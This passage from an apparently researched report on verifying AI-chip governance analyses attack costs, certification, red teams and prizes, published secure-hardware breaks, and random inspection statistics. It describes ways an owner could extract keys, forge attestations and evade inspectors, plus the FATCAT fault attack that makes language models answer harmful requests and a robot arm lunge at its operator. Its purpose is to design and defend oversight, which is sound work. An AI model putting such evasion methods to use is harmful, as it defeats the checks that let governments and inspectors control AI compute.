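| Time: three months, then a week | 5 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise: several fields, then one expert | 5 + 3 | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge: restricted documents, then nothing new | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Samples: six with final firmware, then one operational | 8 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment: specialised | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Window of opportunity: unlimited | 0 + 0 | Not scored |
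| Total | 37 | 29 |

The same attack leaves the product with a High rating under one set of rules and a Moderate rating under the other. Most of the difference comes from how the rules score the number of samples an attack needs. Needing six samples adds many points for an enclosed device, such as a payment terminal, but none for a smartcard. The smartcard rule fits the company better because the company owns 100,000 samples.

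### What the score leaves out

The top rating, High, starts at a level that a large company can easily afford. Under the smartcard rules, any single tool that costs more than €200,000 counts as bespoke, so the score hardly separates an attacker with €1 million from one with €1 billion. The limits on samples are also too low for this owner. For a product made in quantities of 100,000, ENISA's formulas class an attack as impractical, and therefore High, if finding it takes 2,000 samples or repeating it takes 500. The company could sacrifice 2,000 chips for $80 million, which is within the budget in the claim.

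Laboratories also have far less time than attackers. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, while the 50 specialists in the claim could spend 600 in a year. Laboratories can extrapolate from partial results, such as a measurement of how quickly an attack recovers a key, but they cannot extrapolate to a method that nobody has found.

Certificates are also poorly suited to rules that change, because each certificate covers a particular version of a product. ENISA allows a laboratory to test new software on a chip that already has a certificate, but the testing still takes one to three person-months. The approvers could reasonably require certificates for the enclosure and the fixed boot code, which seldom or never change, and check each ruleset by other means.

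The points for the window of opportunity show how much inspections could contribute. If inspectors made it hard for the company to work on a chip unobserved for a week, an attack that needed that long would score nine more points. A laboratory testing the enclosure in isolation has no reason to add those points, and it should not assume inspections that nobody has agreed to.

### One chip or 100,000

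Points for finding an attack correspond roughly to F, the fixed cost of developing it, and points for repeating it correspond roughly to c, the cost of applying it to one more chip. Altering N chips therefore costs F + c × N in total. Common Criteria adds the two kinds of points, so an attack with 23 points for finding and 14 for repeating gets the same score as one with 30 and 7, although the second is probably much cheaper to use on many chips.

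The figures below are illustrative. A method for opening chips one at a time costs $20 million to develop and then $10,000 a chip to use. A class break, in this case a flaw in the signature check, costs $50 million to find and then $1 a chip to exploit.

| | 1 chip | 4,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening each chip | $20.01 million | $60 million | $1.02 billion |
| Class break | $50 million | $50 million | $50.1 million |

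For an attacker who wants the contents of only one chip, opening it is cheaper than the class break. Beyond about 3,000 chips the class break is cheaper, and for the whole data centre it costs about $500 a chip, compared with $10,200 for opening each one. Once the enclosure is reasonably good, spending more on checking the parts that all the chips share may improve the scheme more than spending more on the enclosure.

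With these figures, the design would not meet the claim, because opening 4,000 chips costs $60 million. The manufacturer could raise the cost per chip above $20,000 or make attempts riskier. If half of all attempts destroy the chip, each success takes on average two attempts and one destroyed $40,000 chip, or $60,000 in all. Altering 4,000 chips would then cost $260 million. This strongly supports a tamper response that disables the chip, provided false alarms are rare enough.

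More protection also stops helping beyond a certain point. If the company can buy smuggled chips without a guarantee processor for $80,000 each, it will not pay $200,000 to alter one of its own. The most useful cost of altering a chip is therefore somewhat above the price of an unregulated one, which depends on how well the authorities control the supply.

Nobody has good figures for c, which weakens all such calculations. Petrie and Aarne say it is hard to estimate what it would cost a state to defeat each additional device. Makers of secure hardware publish little about how their enclosures work, and neither kind of certificate includes a cost figure.

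ENISA's smartcard rules do cover one kind of class break. If finding the attack reveals a secret key that all the devices share, repeating the attack adds no points to the score. The hypothetical attack would then score 17 instead of 29, and the rating would fall from Moderate to Basic.

### Reviews, red teams and prizes

Certification can be combined with other kinds of scrutiny, which tend to find different problems.

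| Method | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Comparing products against the same requirements | Limited time and familiar methods |
| Open design review | Finding mistakes and unexplained choices in a design | The factory may build something else |
| Formal verification | Ruling out whole classes of error in code and logic | Physical effects that the model omits |
| Independent red team | Combining several methods, with inside information | Results depend on the team and its budget |
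| Public prize | Attracting people and ideas the manufacturer would not have hired | An unclaimed prize is weak evidence |

An open design conflicts with how Common Criteria awards points. Under the smartcard rules, an attack earns nine points if it needs information that only a few individuals have. Publishing that information removes those points, which could lower a product's rating from High to Enhanced-basic without any change to the chip. A scheme meant to bind several governments cannot rely on secrecy, even though secrecy slows attackers, because each government will want to see the design. The claim for the company therefore assumes that the attacker knows everything except the keys.

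A red team is a group that the manufacturer or a regulator pays to attack the product. It can work faster with "open samples", ENISA's term for chips on which testers can run their own programs or switch off some of the protection. On an AI chip with a disarmed destruction circuit, testers could look for weak spots without losing $40,000 with each mistake. They would then have to repeat the attack on a normal chip, or at least estimate how much harder it would be. ENISA's testers score an attack both with and without the open samples, and the lower total normally counts.

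Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, used a public prize to test the security of the RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple one-chip computer) it released in August 2024. The chip costs about a dollar and has secure boot, detectors for electrical disturbances and a small memory that the owner can write once and then lock. The company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the locked memory. Contestants could buy as many chips as they liked and attack them physically with any equipment. Nobody had won after a month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

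In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced four successful entries to its challenge and paid each the full $20,000. Two used brief electrical disturbances, one used a laser, and one used an ion beam to read the memory directly. Hextree, a security training firm that helped run the challenge, had found a fifth method in separate paid work. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip whose circuits and boot code addressed most of these weaknesses. For the ion-beam method, it recommended storing secrets in a pattern the attack could not read. It also offered another $20,000 for an attack on its encryption software.

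If the challenge had closed after the first month, Raspberry Pi could have advertised a chip that nobody had broken. Four months later, people had found four ways to break it. The published rules and results let buyers judge the chip for themselves, and the company fixed the flaws for far less than the attacks might have cost its customers. But chips already sold kept their original boot code, which can't be changed. A maker of AI chips should therefore hold its challenge on prototypes, before the factory produces 100,000 chips.

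The organiser of a prize for breaking into an AI chip would have to lend out enclosures with cheaper chips inside, because few contestants can buy a $40,000 accelerator to destroy. The prize would also have to compete with other buyers. A company that owns $4 billion worth of chips could pay far more than $20,000 for a method that unlocks them, and a state laboratory would not enter at all.

### Can proof give an absolute guarantee?

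All of these methods look for flaws and can miss some. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that don't depend on finding every flaw. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI system may find. Since a system "can't do what is provably impossible", however intelligent it is, they conclude that people should rely only on hardware whose safety they can prove.

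This is a good argument for software and digital logic. A proof that no input makes the chip accept fewer than three valid signatures covers every input, including ones no tester would try. Programmers have proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, though with enormous effort. Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security code on Nvidia's GPUs also appears to have formal proofs. A suitable proof might have prevented AMD's signature-checking flaw.

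Critics object that a proof covers a model of the chip, not the manufactured chip itself. The axioms might state that a wire carries either a 0 or a 1 and that the processor executes every instruction in order. A laser or a sudden drop in voltage can make both statements false. Even if the boot code on the RP2350 had been provably correct, someone could still have made the processor skip one of its instructions.

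Even with the completeness theorem, knowing whether a property can be proved from the axioms is not enough to tell whether the actual chip has it. If the property has no proof, the theorem guarantees that it fails in some model of the axioms, but that model may not describe the chip. A proof guarantees that the chip has the property only if the chip satisfies the axioms.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this in their list of unsolved problems. They describe any computational model of a physical system as an approximation, and want researchers to put limits on the error. Their goals include proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. They also mention that a malicious manufacturer could add a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction would gradually charge the capacitor until it opened a backdoor, and the capacitor would not appear in the chip's logical design.

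Aarne and Petrie likewise consider physical defences much less suited to formal verification than firmware or logic. Narrower physical claims may be provable, for example that no straight needle thicker than 0.3 mm can pass through a mesh without cutting a wire. Such a proof would assume that the wires are where the drawing puts them, and someone would have to measure that. Proof is likely to be most valuable against class breaks that come from mistakes in logic, and people would still have to test the enclosure by trying to break it.

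### When the rivals do not trust the manufacturer

So far we have assumed that the manufacturer is honest and the chip's owner is the attacker. In an agreement between rival states, each may suspect the other of building a secret flaw into the chips. A certificate from a laboratory in one state would not reassure the other.

Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards in which people have suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of planting weaknesses. One is DES, from the 1970s. Researchers later found that the NSA's unexplained changes had strengthened DES against an attack that was secret at the time, although its key was short. The other is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST withdrew in 2014. The public could read both designs in full but could not tell why the designers had chosen certain values. The designers of an AI chip would therefore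 have to justify each choice as well as publish the design, so that reviewers could question any choice that made no sense for the chip's stated purpose.

A state might still reject a design its rival drew up. Aarne and Petrie suggest the two sides could design the enclosure together from the beginning, since commercial enclosures may not be strong enough for this use anyway. Firmware and logic are easier to check afterwards, so existing open designs might be good enough for those.

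States that cannot cooperate that closely could duplicate the parts. In one version, each of two blocs supplies a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device locks down unless the two processors' outputs match. A backdoor in one processor is useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. The circuit that compares the outputs needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, so each bloc might build one of two nested enclosures.

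Aarne and Petrie think a rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be tolerable. Other problems may be more serious than the cost. If both processors have to agree, either bloc can stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree, which amounts to a kill switch. Two enclosures would also roughly double the false alarms, from 100 to 200 chips a year in the earlier example, and the heat would have to pass through both.

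The blocs could also make the enclosures for each other's chips. Each would then have a strong incentive to build enclosures its rival could not open, and little to gain from leaving a secret way in, since its own chips would be inside the rival's enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licence check might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

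Finally, someone has to check that factories build the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would oversee production, confirm that each device leaves the factory with the right configuration, and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would also look for violations. Enclosures added after the chips leave the factory need further checks, because someone could divert or alter the chips on the way.

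Inspectors could take finished chips at random, cut them open and compare them with the design. If a factory had secretly altered 4,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, examining 74 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, at a cost of about $3 million in chips. To find a batch of only 100 altered chips with the same confidence, inspectors would have to destroy nearly 3,000. The method works only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves and their microscopes can show the alteration, which might be difficult for something as small as a hidden capacitor.

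## What attacks on secure hardware have shown

A laboratory has a few months to attack a new chip, but researchers can keep attacking a product for as long as people own it. The table lists nine attacks published since 2024. Several of them concern confidential computing, which protects a customer's data partly by encrypting it in memory. (DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of server memory.)

| Target | Certificate or claim | Access and cost | Result | Time undetected | Repair |
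|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YubiKey 5 login keys and YubiHSM 2 modules (EUCLEAK, 2024) | Chip family certified to a high Common Criteria level | Physical, about €11,000 | Attacker copies a signing key | 14 years | New devices only |
| Original Xbox One (Bliss, 2026) | Heavily reviewed start-up code, two signatures | Physical | Console runs unsigned code at every level | 12 years | None |
| AMD EPYC Milan server processors (BadFuse, 2026) | Old firmware cannot pass as new | Software only, with control of the server | Attacker forges attestations for any firmware version | Over 4 years | Proposed fixes mostly change fixed code or circuits |
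| Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 (Battering RAM, 2025) | Physical attacks excluded | Limited physical, under €50 | Attacker reaches protected memory | Known exclusion | No software or firmware fix |
| Intel servers with DDR4 (WireTap, 2025) | Physical attacks excluded | Physical, up to $1,000 | Attacker can obtain attestation keys | Known exclusion | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 (TEE.fail, 2025) | Physical attacks excluded | Physical, under $1,000 | Attacker obtains attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers | Known exclusion | No microcode fix from Intel, none planned by AMD |
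| Nvidia workstation GPU (GPUBreach, May 2026) | No specific claim | Software only, on a shared GPU | Attacker steals another program's encryption keys | Not applicable | Error correction blocks it |
| Nvidia GPUs (GPUThor, August 2026) | Error correction as a defence | Software only | Attacker defeats error correction and gains root-level access | About 3 months | Updated guidance from Nvidia |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano and AGX Thor (FATCAT, November 2026) | Encrypted memory without integrity checks | Physical, laboratory equipment | AI models stop refusing harmful requests | Not applicable | Nvidia has acknowledged the report |

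### Broken promises and excluded attacks

Attackers did roughly what the makers of the YubiKey, the Xbox One and the Milan processor had each promised to prevent. A YubiKey is a small device that proves its owner's identity at login, and its chip should protect the key inside even from someone holding the device. Roche notes in *EUCLEAK* that the chip's family can be certified up to EAL6+, close to the top of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels. Microsoft had to protect the Xbox One against the people who bought it, who are in much the same position as a company that owns its AI chips. AMD stressed in its white paper that nobody could put old firmware on a Milan processor and pass it off as current. Shen and Qin did this without opening the machine (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026).

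The three memory attacks of 2025 did not break any such promise. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that vendors have always left physical attacks out of their descriptions of what confidential computing protects against. Intel (2025) said in response to TEE.fail that its position had not changed. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel pointed to an encryption feature on some of its processors that can add protection, and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

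This exclusion is reasonable for most cloud customers, because the cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its customers. But in a scheme for AI chips, the likely attacker is the company that runs the building, so a claim that excludes physical attacks leaves out the case the approvers care about most.

Some people have already relied on confidential computing where it offers no protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchain networks that let a computer join from anywhere in the world if it presents a valid attestation. The researchers broke the guarantees of several such systems, one of which handles millions of dollars a month. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment, mostly by buying second-hand, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. Defenders of these systems had argued that physical attacks need expensive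 equipment and a controlled laboratory.

### What a stolen Intel key meant for Nvidia

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that an H100 can provide confidential computing only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The customer therefore checks two signed statements, one attesting that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode, and the other describing the virtual machine. The customer also has to know that both come from the same computer.

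With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could run AI workloads with no protection while presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. The attestation carried a genuine signature from that other computer's GPU.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the Nvidia GPU's report inside the Intel processor's signed statement. This links the report to that statement as long as the Intel key stays secret, but someone who has the key can sign a new statement around any GPU report.

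Suppose the company's 100,000 accelerators are in 12,500 servers, and the scheme relies on signed statements about them from the servers' Intel processors. The company could then use a key taken from one server to sign statements for all 12,500. Inspectors could prevent this by listing the processor that belongs in each server and accepting its signature only for that server. It would be safer still if each accelerator's security processor signed the whole statement itself, including a random number from the inspector and the identities of the chips connected to it. The company would then have to extract a key from every accelerator it wanted to lie about.

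Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have started checking where a machine is, or accepting only listed processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected machine is in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements from organisations. These measures protect customers against a stranger with a server at home, but much less against a company whose own data centre is the approved location, unless someone else controls access to the machines.

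Attestation can also fail without an attack. Nvidia warns that its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. Older drivers don't recognise the change and report a mismatch. An inspector who treated every failed attestation as tampering would wrongly accuse some owners whose chips had only been repaired.

### How many devices one attack opens

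Each weakness in the table affected a whole product line, or at least one generation of it. The Xbox One attack, for example, works only on the original console, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. But a shared weakness does not always lead to a class break, because the attacker may still have to do some work on each device.

Once an attack has worked on one device, the work needed to extend it to more devices varies a great deal. Someone who wants to copy 100 YubiKeys has to get hold of all 100. Each Milan processor also has its own secret, but an attacker who controls the servers can extract it with software. With TEE.fail, an attacker can use one stolen key to sign false statements about any number of machines.

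These differences would matter to inspectors. If altering one AI chip took a technician a day, altering 4,000 would take 16 technicians a year of 250 working days, and some of them might reveal the work. If software could alter a chip in an hour and ran on many servers at once, one administrator could finish over a weekend. An inspector who later opened racks at random would find every enclosure intact.

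Three of the nine attacks needed only software, so even a perfect enclosure would not have stopped them. The other six required someone to get close to the hardware, and an enclosure covering both the memory and the processor would have made most of them much harder.

### Weaknesses that updates cannot repair

In at least six of the nine cases, the weakness was in code or circuits permanently set at the factory. The Xbox One is the most discouraging example, because Microsoft had followed much of the usual advice. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes start-up code that had only about 19 kilobytes of executable instructions, was heavily reviewed and used dual signatures. The console resisted public attacks for more than a decade. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Markus Gaasedelen, the researcher who broke it, as calling the attack unpatchable.

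Gaasedelen's attack was physical. Reviewers therefore have to check the code's logic and also ask what happens if the processor fails to execute an instruction correctly. OpenTitan's designers try to allow for this. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of OpenTitan's early start-up stages checks important values again right after acting on them. That stage also stores "true" and "false" as two long numbers that differ in eight bits, instead of 1 and 0, so a single flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval.

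The Milan case shows how a design can fail to recover from an earlier flaw. AMD wanted a firmware update to make a processor trustworthy again, even if someone had broken the old firmware. Each processor has a root secret. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v is the root secret hashed 255 − v times, so 248 times for version 7 and 247 times for version 8. Hashing version 8's secret once more gives version 7's, but the hash cannot be reversed, so someone who steals version 7's secret cannot sign as version 8.

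Anyone with the root secret can calculate all of them, and Shen and Qin extracted it. If the ruleset in the earlier example relied on this design, the company could keep its chips on version 7, with its cap of 10^26 operations, and still pass the inspectors' checks by signing statements that the chips were running version 8, with the lower cap.

In a 2021 bulletin, AMD acknowledged one of the flaws that Shen and Qin later used, but gave no technical details. That year, other researchers extracted secrets of this kind from several generations of AMD processors, but they needed physical access, whereas Shen and Qin needed only software. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their work in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a security brief on the first part.

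Caliptra, the open root of trust described earlier, instead includes a hash of the firmware itself when it calculates the next secret, so altered firmware gets a different key. This helps if someone loads altered firmware under a high version number, but not if someone reads the root secret directly, because that person can calculate the key for any firmware.

A maker's fix for a flaw may not reach devices already sold. According to SC Media, Infineon, which made the YubiKey's chip, had a tested patch about 14 weeks after Roche reported the flaw. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a vulnerability record, lists YubiKeys with firmware older than 5.7.0 as affected. Their owners cannot install the new version and have to replace the device. A data-centre owner trying to escape a training cap would not want to replace a vulnerable chip.

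### How long flaws went unnoticed

The flaw in the YubiKey's chip went unnoticed for 14 years. About 80 top-level Common Criteria evaluations missed it, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was about 1 in 60. More likely, the evaluations were not independent, because laboratories used similar methods and perhaps trusted earlier certificates. The 80th certificate for such a product may therefore add very little assurance beyond the first.

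Roche's company, NinjaLab, had already copied a Google Titan login key in 2021. The key used an NXP chip last certified under Common Criteria in 2015. Roche then turned to the Infineon chip, which was more common in such keys. Both flaws were in the code that calculates signatures, which every buyer of a security chip has to rely on.

These delays arguably favour the chipmakers, because a scheme might only need its chips to resist attack until they are obsolete. A generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier work roughly three to four years after the next generation's launch, while more than a decade passed before anyone published these attacks on either the YubiKey's chip or the Xbox One.

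But the date of publication is only the latest possible date of discovery. A researcher has good reasons to publish, whereas a state that found such a flaw would keep it secret and use it. The researchers also had small budgets and much other work. Gaasedelen had to build new tools to make the Xbox One attack possible, and a well-funded team could have built them years earlier. The delays also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. A long period without a public break is some evidence of security, but it should count for less when few people had a reason to attack the product.

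### Faster searches with AI

AI systems are making this kind of search easier, at least for mistakes in firmware and circuit designs. Mjolnir is a set of AI agents that read the source code of roots of trust, propose possible flaws, debate them and try to write tests that reproduce those that remain. MacDonald and colleagues ran it on three open projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, including five in the circuit design of an OpenTitan chip.

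The figure of 64 overstates the number of ways to break in. The researchers found 37 of the bugs by scanning the same Caliptra firmware repeatedly and did not remove duplicates between scans. They also counted missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. When two or more reviewers checked the same Caliptra findings, they agreed only about half the time, largely because one reviewer gave more weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have fixed the bugs, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious they are.

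Scanning Caliptra's main firmware with an AI model cost only about $8 to $180, depending on the model. In a separate test on an older release, one model found 17 of 34 bugs that maintainers had since fixed. In five scans with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan, so a defender who scans the code once may miss flaws that an attacker finds by scanning it again.

The earlier cost comparison assumed that finding a class break would cost $50 million and developing a method for opening individual chips would cost $20 million. If AI systems cut the cost of finding a class break to $1 million, a class break would be the cheaper attack even against a single chip. Defenders can use the same tools first, and Mjolnir has already scanned more than 800 proposed code changes in three projects. But for code and circuits that can't be changed later, defenders lose this advantage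 once production starts, and attackers in 2030 will be able to use that year's AI systems against chips sold in 2027.

### Attacks on current AI hardware

The 2026 attacks on Nvidia hardware targeted the chips most similar to those a scheme would govern. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how a program could steal encryption keys from another program on the same GPU. In the test, the attack recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Switching on error correction, which detects and repairs wrong bits in memory, stopped it. About three months later, OSG (2026), an American consortium for shared research computing, warned in a security notice that another attack, GPUThor, could overwhelm that defence.

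Keys stored in a GPU's general memory are therefore at risk from other software on the chip, which is a good reason to give the guarantee processor its own memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 already keeps its identity key in fuses that only one of its internal processors can read. But Milan's root secret was also in protected fuses, and an attack still exposed it. Because Nvidia's design is largely closed, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has a similar weakness.

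In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked two Nvidia computers of a type used in robots. With physical access, they made language models answer harmful requests that the models normally refuse, and they made a robot arm lunge at its operator. Some of the faults they caused lasted until someone reloaded the model. Nvidia acknowledged their report on 19 October 2026, ten days after receiving it.

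The attack left the stored model and the start-up software unchanged, so secure boot would have passed and an attestation made at start-up would have listed the right firmware. A training cap could fail in the same way if a fault changed the stored count of operations while the correct ruleset was running. These computers encrypt their memory, but by default they do not check whether someone has altered it. A guarantee processor should do both, and keep more than one copy of important values such as the count. Horvath and colleagues also recommend sensors that erase secrets or reset the device when they detect interference.

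None of these three attacks extracted the attestation key from a data-centre accelerator or made one accept unsigned firmware. The computers in FATCAT are small devices whose memory is in separate packages on the circuit board. In an H100, the memory is in the same package as the processor, under several protective layers. Gu and colleagues think reaching it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The cheap equipment used in the 2025 server attacks would not be enough to reach it.

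### What carries over to AI chips

Most of the broken products were easier targets than a flexHEG device would be. None had an enclosure that disabled the processor when someone opened it, so physical attackers could try again after each mistake. On a flexHEG device, every failed attempt might cost a $40,000 chip. These cases are weak evidence of how well a good tamper-responsive enclosure would perform.

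The attackers were also much weaker than the ones a scheme must resist. The $100 million budget in the earlier example claim is 100,000 times the cost of the TEE.fail equipment. The company would own its chips for years and could practise on them in private. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware mechanisms to withstand skilled attackers with large resources, possibly including states. States do not publish what their laboratories can do, so outsiders cannot say how much better those laboratories are than a university team.

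It is prudent to assume that a determined owner can extract the keys from at least a few AI chips during their working lives. Extracting the keys from even one chip could defeat a rule that keeps a trained model inside the chips, but it could not defeat the training cap if each chip has its own key.

The cap is much more exposed to software-only attacks, and the next flaw that allows one may be easier to find than the last. This strengthens the earlier case for spending first on the code and circuits that all the chips share, while the designers can still change them.

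## Watching installed chips and recovering from a breach

If a determined owner can extract the keys from a few AI chips, people outside the company have to look for signs of it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. The four that use checks built into the chips also include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections, which take place when someone suspects a violation.

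Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the main reason. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can undermine its attestation and its signature checks, but most ways of doing so damage the chip, and the damage is very hard to hide from a later inspector. (This applies only to physical attacks. The software attack on AMD's Milan processors would have left no such damage.)

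Aarne and Petrie think a scheme could do without a chip registry only if its enclosures were perfect, its chips could block every violation, and nobody could break the rules using other chips. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when states first rely on flexHEGs.

### What each outside check can reveal

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
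| Registry of chips and owners | A chip that is not where its owner says | Chips that nobody registered |
| Regular attestation | Outdated or altered firmware | False statements signed with an extracted key |
| "All OK" signal | A chip that has detected tampering or gone silent | Tampering that the sensors do not detect |
| Random inspection | Physical damage, and fake or absent chips | Rare tampering and software-only attacks |
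| Cameras and seals | People opening racks or removing chips | Attacks over the network |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, whatever their method | Projects with a few loyal participants |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and preparations for cheating | Small sites, and what the chips compute |

With an "all OK" signal, inspectors treat a missing message as a possible sign of tampering. Every hour, each chip might sign a message that includes a nonce from the inspectors and confirms that its sensors have detected nothing. If tampering erases the signing key, an opened chip can no longer sign the message. But messages also stop when a cable fails. If 0.1% of the company's 100,000 chips are offline on a given day, the company has to explain why 100 chips sent no messages. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are switched on and off, and that owners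 explain the gaps.

Cameras can watch what happens in those gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends placing each camera in view of another and giving it a cryptographic identity. Because AI systems could replace a live feed with a synthetic one, the paper also recommends that inspectors make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

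Checks that rely on people do not depend on the chip's security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as fairly simple and already tried in other fields, but of uncertain effectiveness. If 16 technicians spend a year altering chips, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 56%. With three technicians it is 14%, and a state can reduce it further by choosing people it trusts.

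National intelligence agencies can search for undeclared sites. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. But a hidden AI site may be hard to find, because 4,000 chips at 1,200 watts each use 4.8 megawatts before cooling, which an ordinary factory might also use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should need. In the company's building, 1,000 undeclared chips would add only about 1% to power use, which normal changes in workload could hide.

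### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips rather than every chip. If the company has altered a share f of its chips, each randomly chosen chip has a 1 − f chance of being untouched. The chance that s inspections find at least one altered chip is therefore about 1 − (1 − f)^s. If inspectors recognise only some of the altered chips they examine, f must be multiplied by the share they recognise. The table shows how many inspections give a 95% chance of finding an altered chip.

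| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Inspectors recognise all | Recognise half | Recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 4,000 (4%) | 74 | 149 | 373 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

The formula assumes inspectors could pick the same chip twice, which they would avoid. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on checking AI model files, gives the exact version, which subtracts from 1 the fraction of possible samples that contain no altered item. For 1,000 altered chips, the number of inspections needed falls from 299 to 298. If the company has altered only one chip, inspectors would have to examine 95,000. Random inspection can therefore help enforce the training cap, but it is almost useless for a rule that one compromised chip can break.

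For the training cap, the number of inspections needed per year hardly depends on how many chips the company alters. With 4,000 altered chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes about two years, and with 40,000 it takes about 72 days. The faster run leaves less time for inspections, but each inspection is more likely to find an altered chip. In both cases, about 38 perfect inspections a year give at least a 95% chance of finding an altered chip before the run ends. To catch the company by the halfway point, inspectors would need twice as many.

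Shavit finds the same pattern. Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations by an owner of 100,000 faster chips. If several owners might share a run, inspectors have to sample from all their chips as one pool, which takes many more inspections. Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. A thorough search for tiny alterations would probably take longer per chip than this estimate assumes.

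The table also assumes that inspectors' mistakes are independent. If the company has found a way to tamper with chips that leaves no visible trace, every inspector will miss it, and inspecting more chips won't help. Inspectors should therefore check what the chip does as well as how it looks. They could run a computation of known size and check that the chip counts it correctly, or try to install an update with too few signatures and check that the chip rejects it.

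Inspectors also have to check that the chip in front of them is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. A stronger check is to switch on the chip and request a signed attestation, which a non-working replica cannot produce. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, in case someone has extracted its signing key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small tests.

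The arithmetic fails if the company can keep altered chips out of the sample. If it has hidden 1,000 altered chips elsewhere and inspectors choose from the racks they see, they will find none of them, however many visits they make. Inspectors have to choose serial numbers from the registry instead and treat a missing chip as a finding.

Some chips will be absent because they failed and were replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year, far below the 5% fault rate assumed earlier for comparing enclosures. At that rate the company would replace 450 chips a year. If each replaced chip waited two months for inspectors to witness its destruction, about 75 would be absent at any time, and a sample of 299 would usually include none of them. If the company had also hidden 1,000 chips, the sample would include about three absent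 chips on average. One absence could be innocent, but replacements alone would produce three or more in only about 1 in 600 samples.

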